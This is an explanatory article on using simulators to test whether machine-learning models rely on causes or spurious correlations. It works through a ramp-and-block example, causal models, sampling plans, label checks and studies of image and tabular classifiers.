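# Testing whether models learn causes or correlations with simulated data

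## Causes, correlations and what a simulator can separate

A machine-learning model learns from examples to predict an outcome, called the label. It may rely on what causes the outcome or on something that merely accompanies it in the examples, and its predictions can look the same either way. One way to tell which it relies on is to test it on simulated data. A simulator is a program that computes outcomes from chosen inputs by known rules, such as a physics engine, a game or a renderer (a program that draws an image from a description of a scene). Because testers choose the inputs, they can build cases in which a cause appears without the feature that usually accompanies it, or the reverse. Such cases may be rare or absent in collected data.

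In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) retell an example from medicine. Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from three American hospitals, then looked at which parts of the images it used. One was a metal token that technicians place on the patient, which appears in the corner of the image. Its position differed slightly between hospitals, so it indicated where the X-ray was taken and roughly how common pneumonia was there, but it has no bearing on whether a patient has the disease.

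### A block on a ramp

In a simple example, a block starts at rest on a ramp that slopes at 30 degrees. Gravity pulls the block along the slope with a force of mg sin 30°, and friction can hold it with at most μmg cos 30°, where μ is the friction coefficient between block and ramp. The weight mg cancels, so the block slides if tan 30°, about 0.577, exceeds μ. Half the blocks are steel, with a coefficient of 0.2, so they slide, and the rest are rubber, with a coefficient of 0.8, so they stay in place. The material can be recognised from a block's surface whatever its colour, so a photograph contains enough information to predict correctly whether each block will slide.

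Suppose the photographs come from a factory that makes 95% of its steel blocks grey and 95% of its rubber blocks red, with the two colours swapped in the remaining 5%. Only friction affects what happens, but colour is correlated with friction. A training set like this is called confounded.

A structural causal model states such an arrangement exactly. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, define it as a set of assignments, one for each variable, that compute the variable from its direct causes and a noise term, together with a probability distribution for the noise. For the factory's blocks the assignments are:

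- material := steel or rubber, by a fair coin toss
- friction := 0.2 if steel, 0.8 if rubber
- colour := grey if steel, red if rubber, swapped at random in 5% of cases
- slides := yes if tan(slope) > friction, otherwise no

The sign := means that the right side determines the left, but not the reverse. For example, shoving a rubber block makes it slide but does not turn it into steel. Colour is absent from the last line, and it is associated with sliding only because material affects both, which makes material a confounder. The model also takes some conditions for granted, such as a dry ramp and nobody pushing the block. All causal models do this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out with the example of a gas grill whose equations assume that there is oxygen.

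### Seeing a colour and setting one

Intervening on a variable means replacing its assignment with a chosen value and leaving the other assignments alone. For example, making every block red means replacing the third line with "colour := red". Half the blocks are still steel, and the steel blocks still slide.

Among the factory's red blocks, only 5% slide, because 95% of them are rubber, whereas 50% slide among blocks that the tester has made red. In the usual notation, P(slides | colour = red) = 0.05 while P(slides | do(colour := red)) = 0.5, and for grey the figures are 0.95 and 0.5. Both calculations average the chance of sliding over the two materials (1 for steel, 0 for rubber), but with different weights. When a block is observed to be red, the weights are 5% steel and 95% rubber, because colour is evidence about material, but when the tester sets the colour, they stay at half and half,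 because the intervention cuts the link between material and colour.

Repainting any single block leaves its label unchanged. With friction set to 0.2 on every block, all of them slide, and at 0.8 none do. In the definition that Schölkopf and von Kügelgen adopt, one variable has a causal effect on another if at least two settings of the first give different distributions of the second. By that definition, friction has an effect on sliding and colour has none. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen use toy data on two genes that have the same strong correlation with a bodily trait. Knocking out the first gene lowers the trait, but knocking out the second leaves it unchanged because a common cause drives both that gene and the trait. The two correlations alone don't show which gene affects the trait.

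In principle, the same experiment could be done by painting real blocks, with a coin toss deciding each block's colour, much as in a randomised drug trial. But paint can also change a block's friction, so the experimenter would be intervening on two things at once. In a simulator, colour and friction are inputs that can be varied separately, and such inputs are called factors. Physics engines are seldom written as a tidy list of equations, but some theoretical work explains why causal language still applies to them. *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models* (2018) defines interventions directly on simulation programs, and *Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models* (2018) extends the idea to programs that draw random numbers.

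A simulator can also render the same steel block twice, once in grey and once in red, with the same lighting, position and random draws. The result is a matched pair, two cases that are identical except for one factor and its effects. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) describes stress tests of machine-learning models as pairs of inputs that differ by an intervention on one variable. The simulator records the noise terms, whereas with collected data one would have to infer them before working out how the same block would have looked in red.

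### Why ordinary test accuracy is not enough

The usual way to test a model is to set aside a random part of the collected data and measure accuracy on it. Such a test set might contain 1,000 of the factory's blocks: 475 grey steel, 475 red rubber, 25 red steel and 25 grey rubber. A rule that uses only colour (grey slides, red stays) is right about the first two groups and wrong about the others, so it scores 95%. A balanced test set contains every chosen combination of factors equally often, here 250 blocks of each kind. On that set the colour rule scores 50%, the same as random guessing.

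| | Grey steel | Red rubber | Red steel | Grey rubber | Collected data | Balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of collected data | 47.5% | 47.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | | |
| Colour rule | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 95% | 50% |
| Friction rule | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Friction rule with 5% random errors | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The ordinary test separates the colour rule (95%) from the friction rule (100%) only because the friction rule in the second row never errs. Real models make mistakes, and the last row describes one that uses friction but misreads one surface in twenty, whatever its colour. On collected data it also scores 95%, so a tester who sees only the score cannot tell it from the colour rule. If the factory had never swapped a colour, even the flawless friction rule would have tied with the colour rule.

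More data of the same kind would not help. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen explain that statistical learning theory bounds a model's error on future cases by its training error plus a term that shrinks as the training set grows, provided that training and future cases are drawn independently from the same distribution. The colour rule satisfies this bound, with an error of 5% in training and 5% on every later batch from the same factory. A million extra photographs would only give a more precise estimate of that error.

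Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, conclude that a statistical model predicts reliably only while conditions stay the same, whereas structural causal models and physical models also cover interventions. In their example, open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing them does not stop it. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) argues that this limit comes from assuming a single distribution, which is common in statistical work but not essential to it. A probabilistic model can represent an intervention if it specifies which influences the intervention removes. The dispute changes little for someone testing a model, because on either view somebody has to supply that information, which a set of labelled photographs does not contain.

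A network trained on the factory's photographs may not adopt the colour rule. The friction rule fits them better by five points, and the 50 exceptions may be enough to teach it. In *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023) studied when exceptions suffice. They generated points in a plane from a causal graph with two binary variables, and trained networks on a mixture of ordinary samples and samples in which they had intervened on one of the variables. They measured reliance on the wrong feature by the relative fall in accuracy from ordinary test samples to intervened ones. (For the colour rule on the ramp, with the balanced test as the intervened one, the fall is 45 points out of 95, or 47%.) Where a straight line could separate the classes, accuracy hardly fell until ordinary samples made up about 99% of the training data. Where the correct boundary was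 harder to learn than the spurious one, the fall grew with the difficulty and shrank as the networks got larger. So one has to test a model to find out what it has learned, because the correlation in the training data is not enough to determine it.

### What "spurious" means

Most people in the field would call the link between colour and sliding a spurious correlation, but they would not all mean the same thing by the term. Bell and Wang read 287 machine-learning papers on the subject and found that only 12 (about 4%) used a causal definition. In 44% of the papers, a correlation was spurious because it failed to carry over to unseen data, and in 36% because it seemed irrelevant to the task. Other definitions were based on social harm or on what a human would have used. Many papers used more than one definition.

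*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) analyses two precise definitions of a spurious feature. The first is from *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021), which argues that any single feature that predicts the label in a language-understanding task is spurious, because context can reverse the meaning of any word. For example, a review containing "amazing" may be sarcastic. This definition is observational, since it depends only on whether the label's probabilities are uniform given the feature. The second definition is causal and depends on whether changing the feature would change the label.

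Eisenstein uses a toy grammar for restaurant reviews to show that a feature can be informative about a label without having a causal effect on it, and vice versa. If reviewers happen to like pizza, the word "pizza" predicts a positive review, but swapping it for "sushi" in a given sentence doesn't change the sentiment. Colour on the ramp is also informative without having a causal effect. For the reverse case, suppose that half of all positive reviews and half of all negative ones use a negation ("wasn't disappointing", "wasn't delicious"). Then neither the verb nor the adjective predicts the sentiment by itself, but changing either one flips it.

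His grammar also fits the ramp numerically. It gives each of the two common pairings (pizza with praise, sushi with complaint) a probability of (1 + α)/4 and each of the two rare ones (1 − α)/4. The factory's blocks correspond to α = 0.9 and the balanced test to α = 0, and the colour rule's accuracy is (1 + α)/2. Eisenstein remarks that it is not hard to imagine a domain where α changes sign. A second factory with the opposite correlation, α = −0.9, would reduce the colour rule's accuracy to 5%.

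In the ramp example, the observational definition would class material as spurious along with colour, since steel predicts sliding perfectly. That makes it a poor general standard for simulator tests, though Gardner and colleagues never meant it for ramps. The definition by failure on new data has a different weakness, because someone must decide which new data count. Sreekumar and Boddeti count only "natural" shifts, such as a stop sign with chipped edges, and exclude a green stop sign. Whether colour on the ramp is spurious would then depend on what other factories do.

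Here, a spurious correlation is an association between a feature and the label that disappears when someone sets the feature by intervention. One can check this directly in a simulator, where setting the colour at random removes its association with the label. As Eisenstein acknowledges, the definition requires a causal model of the task, and nobody can write a complete one for ordinary language.

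A spurious correlation may still be useful for prediction. Bell and Wang give the example of bright nights and large tides, which go together because the phase of the moon drives both, so someone without a tide table could use the brightness of the night to estimate the tide. A spurious correlation can also arise when a feature is an effect of the label. Scratches on a ramp show that a block has slid, but scratching the ramp with a nail doesn't make a block slide. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, reproduce a synthetic data set with this structure. A cause X has variance E², where E differs between environments, the label is Y = X + noise of variance E², and a later trace is Z = Y + noise of variance 1. Predicting Y from X by linear regression gives a slope of 1 in every environment. Predicting Y from Z gives a slope of 2E²/(2E²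 + 1), which is 0.67 when E = 1 and 0.95 when E = 3, so a model fitted to the trace in one environment will have the wrong slope in another.

### How test data can differ from training data

Test data are in-distribution if they come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. A random split of the factory's photographs gives in-distribution test data. Yu and colleagues note that there is no equally simple way to get out-of-distribution data, because a distribution can differ from the training distribution in endlessly many ways. No model can handle all these differences, so a tester has to specify which one the test covers.

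The balanced test is mildly out-of-distribution. Red steel makes up 25% of its blocks, but the training data also included some, at 2.5%.

A stricter test uses a combination of factor values that is absent from training, although each value appears there separately. Suppose we remove the 25 red steel blocks from the training photographs and test only on red steel. The training set still contains red rubber blocks and grey steel ones. The colour rule now fits 950 of the remaining 975 training blocks (97.4%) but gets every test block wrong, while the friction rule gets them all right. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives a similar small example in language. The training phrases are "very good" and "not bad", both positive, and "very bad" and "not good", both negative. No single word predicts the label, but a model that has only memorised the pairs will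 label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good".

Extrapolation is prediction for factor values outside the range seen in training. If the training ramps slope between 20 and 35 degrees, the tangent of the slope runs from 0.36 to 0.70. This is always above steel's coefficient of friction and below rubber's, so steel always slides and rubber never does. Everything slides at 45 degrees, where the tangent is 1, and nothing slides at 10 degrees, where it is 0.18. A model that had learned "steel slides, rubber stays" would therefore score 100% on a test that balances colour and material at any slope in the training range, but only 50% at 10 or 45 degrees.

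## Choosing inputs and checking labels in a simulated test

A test of a model trained on the factory's photographs needs more than the four kinds of block in the balanced set. Slope, lighting and camera position vary too, and any of them might change the model's answer. A tester can proceed in seven steps:

1. List the factors that the simulator can set, with the values or range to test for each.
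2. Mark the factors that cause the label.
3. Exclude combinations that are impossible.
4. Choose a sampling plan, which is a rule for picking the cases to run.
5. Run the simulator to produce the inputs and their labels.
6. Check that the labels are right and that the inputs contain enough information to predict them.
7. Score the model separately in each cell, a cell being one combination of factor values.

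### Listing the factors

For the ramp, the list might have six entries: friction (with a visibly different surface for each coefficient), slope, block size, colour, light direction and camera angle. Friction and slope cause the label. Block size does not, because the weight cancels out, and the last three affect only the picture. One can check these marks by repeatedly varying one factor, with the others at various settings, and seeing whether the label ever changes. The check might show, for example, that block size affects the label in some tasks if the simulator includes air resistance.

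Tang and Jia (2023), in *A New Benchmark*, list the settings they used to render images of ten classes of object in Blender. They place the camera 0.8 to 2.4 units from the object, in any compass direction. A single lamp stands 1 to 7 units from a fixed point, at an elevation of 15 to 70 degrees. They pick the surface texture and background photograph at random. The label is the class of the three-dimensional model they load, so nobody has to annotate the images. These settings also limit what a test can find. For instance, every scene has one lamp, so the images can't be used to test how well a classifier works on scenes with two.

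Some combinations of inputs make no sense, such as an icy ramp at 40 °C or a camera below the floor. A tester should remove these but keep combinations that are merely rare, since rare ones are often the reason for using a simulator. If removing impossible combinations leaves icy ramps only at low temperatures, temperature and friction will be correlated in the test set, and a model that uses temperature will score somewhat better for it. It is then safer to compare icy and dry ramps only at temperatures where both can exist.

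### Four sampling plans

A full grid runs every combination of the factors' values. Six factors with ten values each give one million cases, which take more than eleven days to run at one second per case. A continuous factor such as slope must first be reduced to a limited set of values. If those are 20, 22, 24 degrees and so on, the grid doesn't test slopes in between, such as 21 degrees.

Pairwise coverage needs far fewer cases. It requires every combination of values from two different factors, such as red with a 30-degree slope, to occur in at least one case. Six factors form 15 pairs, each with 100 combinations of values, so there are 1,500 combinations to cover. Each case covers 15 of them, so at least 100 cases are needed.

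Mathematicians call a table of such cases a covering array. Grömping (2026), in *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables*, describes a construction that reaches the minimum number of cases if the number of values per factor is a prime or a power of a prime. Ten is neither, but eleven is prime, and with eleven values per factor the construction gives 121 cases for up to twelve factors. Replacing each occurrence of the eleventh value with any of the other ten keeps all the pairs among those ten. The smallest array for the ramp therefore has between 100 and 121 cases.

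Deleting a case because it contains an impossible pair also removes its 14 other pairs, some of which may not occur in any other case. Grömping leaves such constraints out of her catalogue, and a tester who has them needs software that accounts for them when building the array.

A pairwise test can miss failures that occur only with a particular combination of three values. The six factors have 20,000 triples of values, and 100 cases contain at most 2,000 of them. If a model fails only on red blocks on a steep slope with the light behind them, the test has about a one in ten chance of including that triple.

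Software engineers accept this risk because most program failures depend on only a few factors. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, give the example of code that fails only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300. In a NASA application, 67% of the failures required only one particular input value, 93% required at most two, and 98% at most three. They still warn that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% of a system's bugs, or more. NIST, the US standards agency that published their guide, recommends covering combinations of five to seven factors for autonomous systems, because nearly all known failures involve at most six. The ramp has six factors, so six-way coverage means testing the full grid.

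These percentages describe conventional programs, where a fault usually sits in a particular branch of the code. A neural network has no such branches, and it may get a combination wrong once but right under slightly different lighting. One case per pair is therefore enough to find some failures but not to measure accuracy.

In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) examined whether coverage is related to a learned model's errors. They trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. Each image had four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how dark it is, and its position in a compressed representation computed by a second network. They called an image covered if all six pairs of its factor values occurred in the training images. With digits rotated by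 45 degrees, the classifier got 49% of the covered images right and 18% of the others. At 15 degrees, the figures were 96% and 81%.

Images with pairs that were absent from training were therefore harder. Cody and colleagues present their results as refuting Li and colleagues, who had argued that coverage is unrelated to errors on natural images. But Cody and colleagues also found no correlation between coverage and error in their first experiments. It appeared only when they added the compressed representation, because rotation hardly changes darkness or loops. A tester who leaves out the relevant factor can reach complete coverage without any sign that it is missing.

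Latin hypercube sampling suits continuous factors. It picks 100 cases by dividing each factor's range into 100 equal strips, using every strip once, and matching the strips of different factors at random. The cases include 100 different slopes, whereas a ten-by-ten grid would include only ten. The method spreads cases evenly over each factor but not over combinations of factors. If two factors are divided into tenths, about a third of the 100 pairs of tenths will contain no case. More elaborate versions reduce these gaps.

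A failure search uses the results so far to choose the next case. If a model barely gets a red steel block right, the search might vary the slope and the light in whatever direction lowers the model's confidence in the correct answer. This can find rare failures within a few hundred runs. But the search may stay near the first failure and miss other kinds. The share of failures among its cases also does not estimate how often the model fails, because 90 failures in 100 cases may all come from a thousandth of the possible scenes. A search also tends to collect the simulator's mistakes, because it counts any mismatch between prediction and label as a failure, even when the label is wrong.

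| Plan | Cases for six factors with ten values | What it covers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 1,000,000 | Every combination of the listed values | Behaviour between the values |
| Pairwise coverage | 100 to 121 | Every pair of values at least once | Most failures that need three or more values |
| Latin hypercube | Any number, such as 100 | The whole range of each factor | Many combinations |
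| Failure search | Any number | Regions near known or suspected failures | Failures elsewhere, and the failure rate |

The plans work well together. For example, one might scan all six factors with a pairwise array, then run a full grid over friction, colour and slope with many random settings of the other three, and use the remaining time for a search.

### Equal coverage and real frequencies

All four plans ignore how often a combination occurs in practice, which is an advantage when studying rare conditions. If a condition occurs in 1 of every 10,000 natural draws on average, it takes about a million draws to expect 100 cases, and 10,000 draws have a 37% chance of containing none. In a simulator, one can set the condition and run 100 cases. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, list extreme weather, heavy occlusion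 and sensor artefacts among the conditions too scarce in real test sets for a reliable estimate. They add that researchers have used synthetic images much less for testing than for training.

The same argument applies to the ramp, where the informative blocks are the crossed ones, red steel and grey rubber. About 50 of 1,000 natural draws are crossed. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent cases is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is largest at p = 0.5. For 50 cases that is 7.1 percentage points, so an estimate of 50% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 36% to 64%. A balanced set of 1,000 has 500 crossed blocks, which reduces the worst-case standard error to 2.2 points. The estimate for the ordinary pairings becomes less precise, with its worst-case standard error rising from 1.6 points to 2.2.

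The average score on a balanced set is not a forecast of accuracy in use, since a quarter of the factory's blocks are not red steel. To get the forecast, one multiplies each cell's accuracy by the cell's real frequency and adds up the results:

expected accuracy = Σ (real frequency of cell × accuracy in cell)

Suppose a model scores 98% on each of the ordinary pairings, 60% on red steel and 72% on grey rubber.

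| | Grey steel | Red rubber | Red steel | Grey rubber | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in cell | 98% | 98% | 60% | 72% | |
| Weights in the balanced test | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 82.0% |
| Weights at the factory | 47.5% | 47.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 96.4% |
| Weights at a factory with the colours reversed | 2.5% | 2.5% | 47.5% | 47.5% | 67.6% |

The manager of the first factory can expect about 96% of predictions to be right. Someone checking whether the model relies on colour will learn more from the 82%, and most from the four separate accuracies. The results should include both the 96.4% and the 82%. Readers couldn't work out from the 96.4% alone what would happen at the other factory, and the 82% alone might make them think the model is much worse at its present job than it is.

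Equal coverage barely reduces precision here. With 250 blocks in each cell, the reweighted estimate of 96.4% has a standard error of 0.6 points, the same to one decimal place as for 1,000 natural draws. The cells with less certain estimates have small weights, and the heavily weighted cells have accuracies near 100%, where the error is small.

Reweighting requires real frequencies from collected data or an expert's estimate, because a simulator can't be used to find out how often a factory paints steel red. It also assumes that the blocks in a simulated cell resemble the real blocks in that cell. If all the simulated red steel is brightly lit and most real red steel is in shadow, weighting the red steel cell correctly will not fix any resulting error in its measured accuracy.

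### When simulated labels are unreliable

A simulator gives every case a definite label, even when the label depends on its arithmetic. On the ramp, a rubber block with a friction coefficient of 0.8 starts to slide at a slope of 38.7 degrees. If the coefficient could be off by 0.01 in either direction, the threshold could be anywhere between 38.3 and 39.0 degrees. A model that disagrees with the simulator at 38.8 degrees may well be right about a real block. One remedy is to put all cases within that margin in a separate cell and leave it out of the main score. Another is to run each of these cases with many coefficients from the plausible range and label it with the resulting probability.

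Time steps can also cause wrong labels. Most physics engines calculate motion in small steps, and long steps produce errors. Suppose the label is whether a steel block at rest on the 30-degree ramp travels 1.65 metres in its first second. Its acceleration is 9.81 × (sin 30° − 0.2 × cos 30°) = 3.21 m/s², so it travels 1.60 metres and the correct label is "no". A simple engine updates the block's speed at the start of each step, then moves the block at that speed until the next step.

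| Time step | Calculated distance | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.76 m | yes |
| 0.05 s | 1.68 m | yes |
| 0.025 s | 1.64 m | no |
| Exact solution | 1.60 m | no |

The standard check is to halve the time step and see whether anything changes. Here, halving it once leaves the label at "yes", which is still wrong, but reduces the distance by 0.08 metres to 1.68. The method's error is proportional to the step, so the first halving removed half of the error and another 0.08 metres remain. Subtracting this remainder gives the correct distance of 1.60 metres. It is therefore better to compare the quantity that determines the label, rather than only the label, and to keep halving the step until the remaining error is smaller than the gap between that quantity and the threshold.

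Collisions need more care because their errors shrink less smoothly as the steps get shorter. A small ball that moves 20 centimetres per step can pass through a wall 8 centimetres thick if the engine checks for contact only at the end of each step. It may also pass through at 10 centimetres per step, but at 5 centimetres it has to land inside the wall at least once.

In chaotic systems, such as a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another), small differences grow exponentially. If an error grows tenfold every second, a difference of a millionth of a degree becomes a full degree after six seconds. Shorter time steps delay the problem, but the computer's rounding errors eventually cause it anyway. To check for this, the tester can repeat each run with starting values that differ by too little for the model to detect in its input. If the labels differ between runs, no model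 could have predicted them. The tester can then ask about an earlier moment instead, or compare the model's stated probabilities with the spread of outcomes.

A label can also be correct but impossible to infer. If thick paint covers the whole block, a photograph no longer shows whether it is steel or rubber. No model could then beat 50% on a balanced set at 30 degrees, but a model that uses colour would still score 95% on the factory's own blocks. Using colour would be the best strategy, and a low score on the balanced set would not be evidence that the model misunderstands friction. Rendering the same scene once with each material can reveal this problem. If the two images are identical pixel for pixel but the labels differ, the input does not contain the information needed to infer the label. If the images differ, people can label a sample of them to check whether the difference is visible.

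Testing cases with known answers catches the cruder mistakes. A block on a level surface should stay still, and a pendulum without friction should keep its total energy. On the ramp, the formula tan(slope) > friction gives the right label for every case, so any label that disagrees with it away from the threshold comes from a bug.

### Matched pairs

A model can score the same in two cells even if the difference between them changes many of its answers. Suppose it gets 80 of 100 grey blocks right, and also 80 of 100 red copies of the same blocks. It may have been right about the same 80 blocks both times, or it may have been right about only 60 of them in both colours. In the second case, changing the colour changed the answer for 40 blocks, with 20 going from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right.

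Matched pairs of inputs, which differ in only one factor, directly test whether a model's predictions depend on that factor. Hofmeijer and colleagues note that holding everything else fixed lets a tester attribute a change in performance to the factor that changed. If that factor does not cause the label, the model should make the same prediction for both inputs. When there are only two possible labels and the predictions differ, exactly one of them is wrong.

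Pairs also make comparisons more precise, because difficult lighting or an awkward angle affects both members alike and cancels out when their results are compared. With 250 separate blocks of each colour and an accuracy near 80%, the difference between the two accuracies has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. If the blocks form 250 matched pairs and the model changes its answer in 2% of them, the standard error is below 0.9 points.

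Tang and Jia compared results on images with and without backgrounds, but the two groups of images were not matched. They trained a standard image network on a fixed set of 12,000 images per class, without data augmentation. It scored 87.6% on new images with backgrounds and 78.6% on images without. When they rendered fresh images for every training step, the scores were 98.2% and 96.4%. They treat good results without a background as evidence that a model does not rely on context, but they had assigned the backgrounds at random, so the network had no link between background and class to learn, apart from chance pairings in the fixed set. The nine-point drop may have occurred only because the network had never seen an object without a background. A test for a learned shortcut would need a training set in which background and class are correlated, for example with aeroplanes mostly in front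 of sky, and test images showing the same aeroplane over sky and over grass.

Keeping everything else the same takes some care, because simulators often draw all their random numbers from one sequence. If red paint requires one more draw than grey, every later draw shifts by one, and the red block ends up in a different position under different light. Giving each factor its own sequence prevents this. The pairs should also cover many settings of the other factors, because colour might affect the model's answer only in dim light.

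A model that gives the same answer to everything passes every colour test of this kind. The set therefore also needs pairs in which a cause changes enough to alter the label, such as the same block in the same light with its steel surface replaced by rubber. The model's prediction should change to match the label.

### Reference predictors and the tabular study

A model's score is easier to interpret alongside the scores of simple predictors that rely on known features. Two especially useful ones are a predictor that receives only the causes and one that receives only the spurious features. In the ramp example, these are the friction rule, which scores 100% on the balanced test, and the colour rule, which scores 50%. Such predictors can also reveal faults in the test itself. If a predictor with access to friction and slope scores well below 100%, something is wrong with the labels. If the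 colour rule scores well above 50%, colour and label are still correlated in the test set.

A model that scores 80% overall falls between the two. If it scores about 80% in all four cells, it probably uses friction but gets one surface in five wrong. If it scores 100% on the ordinary pairings and 60% on the crossed ones, that suggests it partly relies on colour.

In *Entangled by Design*, Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026) combined swaps of single factors with reference predictors. They tested two tabular in-context learners, models that receive a table of labelled examples and a new row, then predict the row's label without further training. One was TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on synthetic tables. The other was ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights, which they fitted afresh to each table.

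They generated the tables from a structural causal model of patients in several hospitals. Each row has three columns C that stand for the patient's health, three columns S for distortions from the hospital's equipment, and four columns of noise. A hidden variable U, such as the patient's background, influences both S and the outcome Y:

- S := β_S × U + noise + an offset for the hospital
- Y := average of C + β_Y × U + noise

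Like colour on the ramp, S helps to predict Y within one hospital but has no effect on it.

To measure what a model uses, Vlontzos and colleagues replace the S columns of a row with values from another simulated hospital, keep everything else the same, and record how much the prediction changes. They do the same with the C columns. Their causal sensitivity ratio is the average change from swapping S divided by the average change from swapping C. A model that ignores S scores 0. A model that gave equal weight to both would score about 1.5, rather than the 1 they describe as equal sensitivity. This is because the replacement values of S come from a hospital with a different average, so S changes about 1.5 times as much as C in a typical swap.

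For ridge regression with S and C on the same scale, they prove (in the simplified case of one column each) that the ratio approaches

1.516 × (association of S with Y) / (association of C with Y)

With target associations of 0.7 and 0.3, the formula gives a ratio of 3.54, and the measured ratio for ridge regression was 3.56. TabPFN did worse in the same setting, with a ratio of 5.78, but its ratio exceeded that of ridge regression in only 15 of 64 settings, mostly ones where S was strongly associated with the outcome. More examples did not help. In a setting with a strong spurious association, raising the number of examples from 16 to 512 increased the ratio for ridge regression from 2.00 to 3.48.

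The reference predictor that saw only C scored 0.000, as it should, and the one that saw only S scored between 4.1 and 8.3, depending on the setting. On a scale from 0 for the first to 1 for the second, TabPFN averaged 0.42 when the S columns had twice their normal size. The upper end of this scale is less reliable than the lower end because the score is a ratio with the response to C in the denominator. A predictor that didn't respond to C at all would have an infinite score, so the finite values must partly reflect how the calculation handles very small responses. Reporting the responses to S and C separately avoids this problem.

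Vlontzos and colleagues do report them for one experiment, in which they tried to stop TabPFN from using S. For every labelled example, they added a copy with the same outcome but S taken from another hospital, so the table contained matched pairs. The average movement from swapping S fell from 1.89 to 0.05, and the ratio fell from 5.78 to 0.07. The average movement from swapping C rose from 0.14 to 1.35, so TabPFN had not simply become unresponsive.

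However, its predictions for new hospitals did not improve. Their typical error rose from 3.49 to 3.54, while the same change reduced ridge regression's error from 5.15 to 3.39. In a test on measurements from real pancreas cells with an artificial confounder added, the method cut the ratio from 3.42 to 0.38 but raised the error from 1.74 to 9.12. The researchers attribute the rise to the swapped rows, which did not resemble the output of any real sequencing technology. A test should therefore measure both whether a model ignores a spurious feature and how well it predicts.

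## Image classifiers tested on rendered objects

A tester who receives a finished image classifier usually has only a rough idea of what its training images contained. If the tester renders the training images as well as the test images, they know which features always appeared together in training and can show the network images in which those features no longer do. Three studies from 2021 and 2023 did this with increasingly realistic pictures: coloured digits, simple objects, and animals in scenes from a game engine. Their networks are small and old by today's standards, so their scores do not describe current models. Tests from 2026 cover newer models that answer questions about images.

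### Digits with two tied factors

*DiagViB-6* (Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues, 2021) composes each image from six factors: shape, hue, lightness, texture, size and position. The shape is a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. A program turns the digit into a silhouette and fills it with a light and a dark tone of one hue, mixed according to a pattern such as wood or bricks. It then resizes the digit and places it on a grey background. The 10 digits, 6 hues, 4 levels of lightness, 5 textures, 5 sizes and 9 positions give 54,000 combinations. Each class covers a range of cases, so "red" is any hue within 15 degrees of pure red on the colour wheel, and a 4 can be any four in MNIST.

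Each experiment uses three classes of every factor. The network must name one factor, and another serves as a possible shortcut. For example, the network might have to say whether the digit is a 2, a 3 or a 4, when the hues are blue, green and red. Digits and hues form nine pairings, but a fully tied training set contains only three of them, with every 2 blue, every 3 green and every 4 red. The other four factors vary at random. The test images show the six missing pairings, such as a red 2.

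A network can classify every training image correctly using either hue or shape alone. On the test images, relying only on hue gives 0% accuracy, since a red 2 is labeled a 4, while relying only on shape gives 100%. Guessing gives 33%. ResNet18, a small standard image network, scored 0%. It could distinguish the shapes, since it classified them almost perfectly after training on all nine pairings of hue and shape.

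When each digit in the training set always has its own hue, the data favour neither shape nor hue as the rule, so the 0% shows only which feature the network picks up more readily. Naming the digit and naming the hue are then the same task, with the same images and only the names of the labels changed. This explains why, as Eulig and colleagues noticed, the accuracy on shape when hue is the shortcut and the accuracy on hue when shape is the shortcut usually add up to about 100%. The same is true of other pairs of factors.

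ResNet18 relied on position over every other factor and almost never relied on texture over another factor. This ranking depended partly on earlier training. A larger network, ResNet50, whose layers were fixed after training on ImageNet photographs, often used hue when the task was to identify position. Its average accuracy on position was 68%, against 100% for the same architecture trained from scratch. Eulig and colleagues suggest that training on ImageNet created little need to represent where an object is.

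They then loosened the tie in two ways. In the first, they let 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images break the rule and tested on the pairings that were rare in training. In the second, they added whole pairings, such as green 2s, to the three tied ones and tested on pairings still missing. The table shows ResNet18's accuracy on each factor, averaged over the five other factors that could be tied to it.

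| Training set | Position | Hue | Lightness | Size | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine pairings | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 62% |
| Three tied pairings | 100% | 74% | 57% | 33% | 41% | 2% |
| Tied, plus one pairing | 100% | 83% | 71% | 47% | 51% | 8% |
| Tied, plus three pairings | 100% | 95% | 86% | 62% | 76% | 19% |
| Tied, with 5% exceptions | 100% | 100% | 93% | 93% | 99% | 39% |
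| Tied, with 20% exceptions | 100% | 100% | 98% | 95% | 99% | 54% |

A 5% share, the same as that of the factory's swapped blocks, was enough here for every factor except texture. Accuracy on shape with hue as the shortcut rose from 0% to 98%. Sreekumar and Boddeti's networks, on their easier tasks, also needed only a few exceptions.

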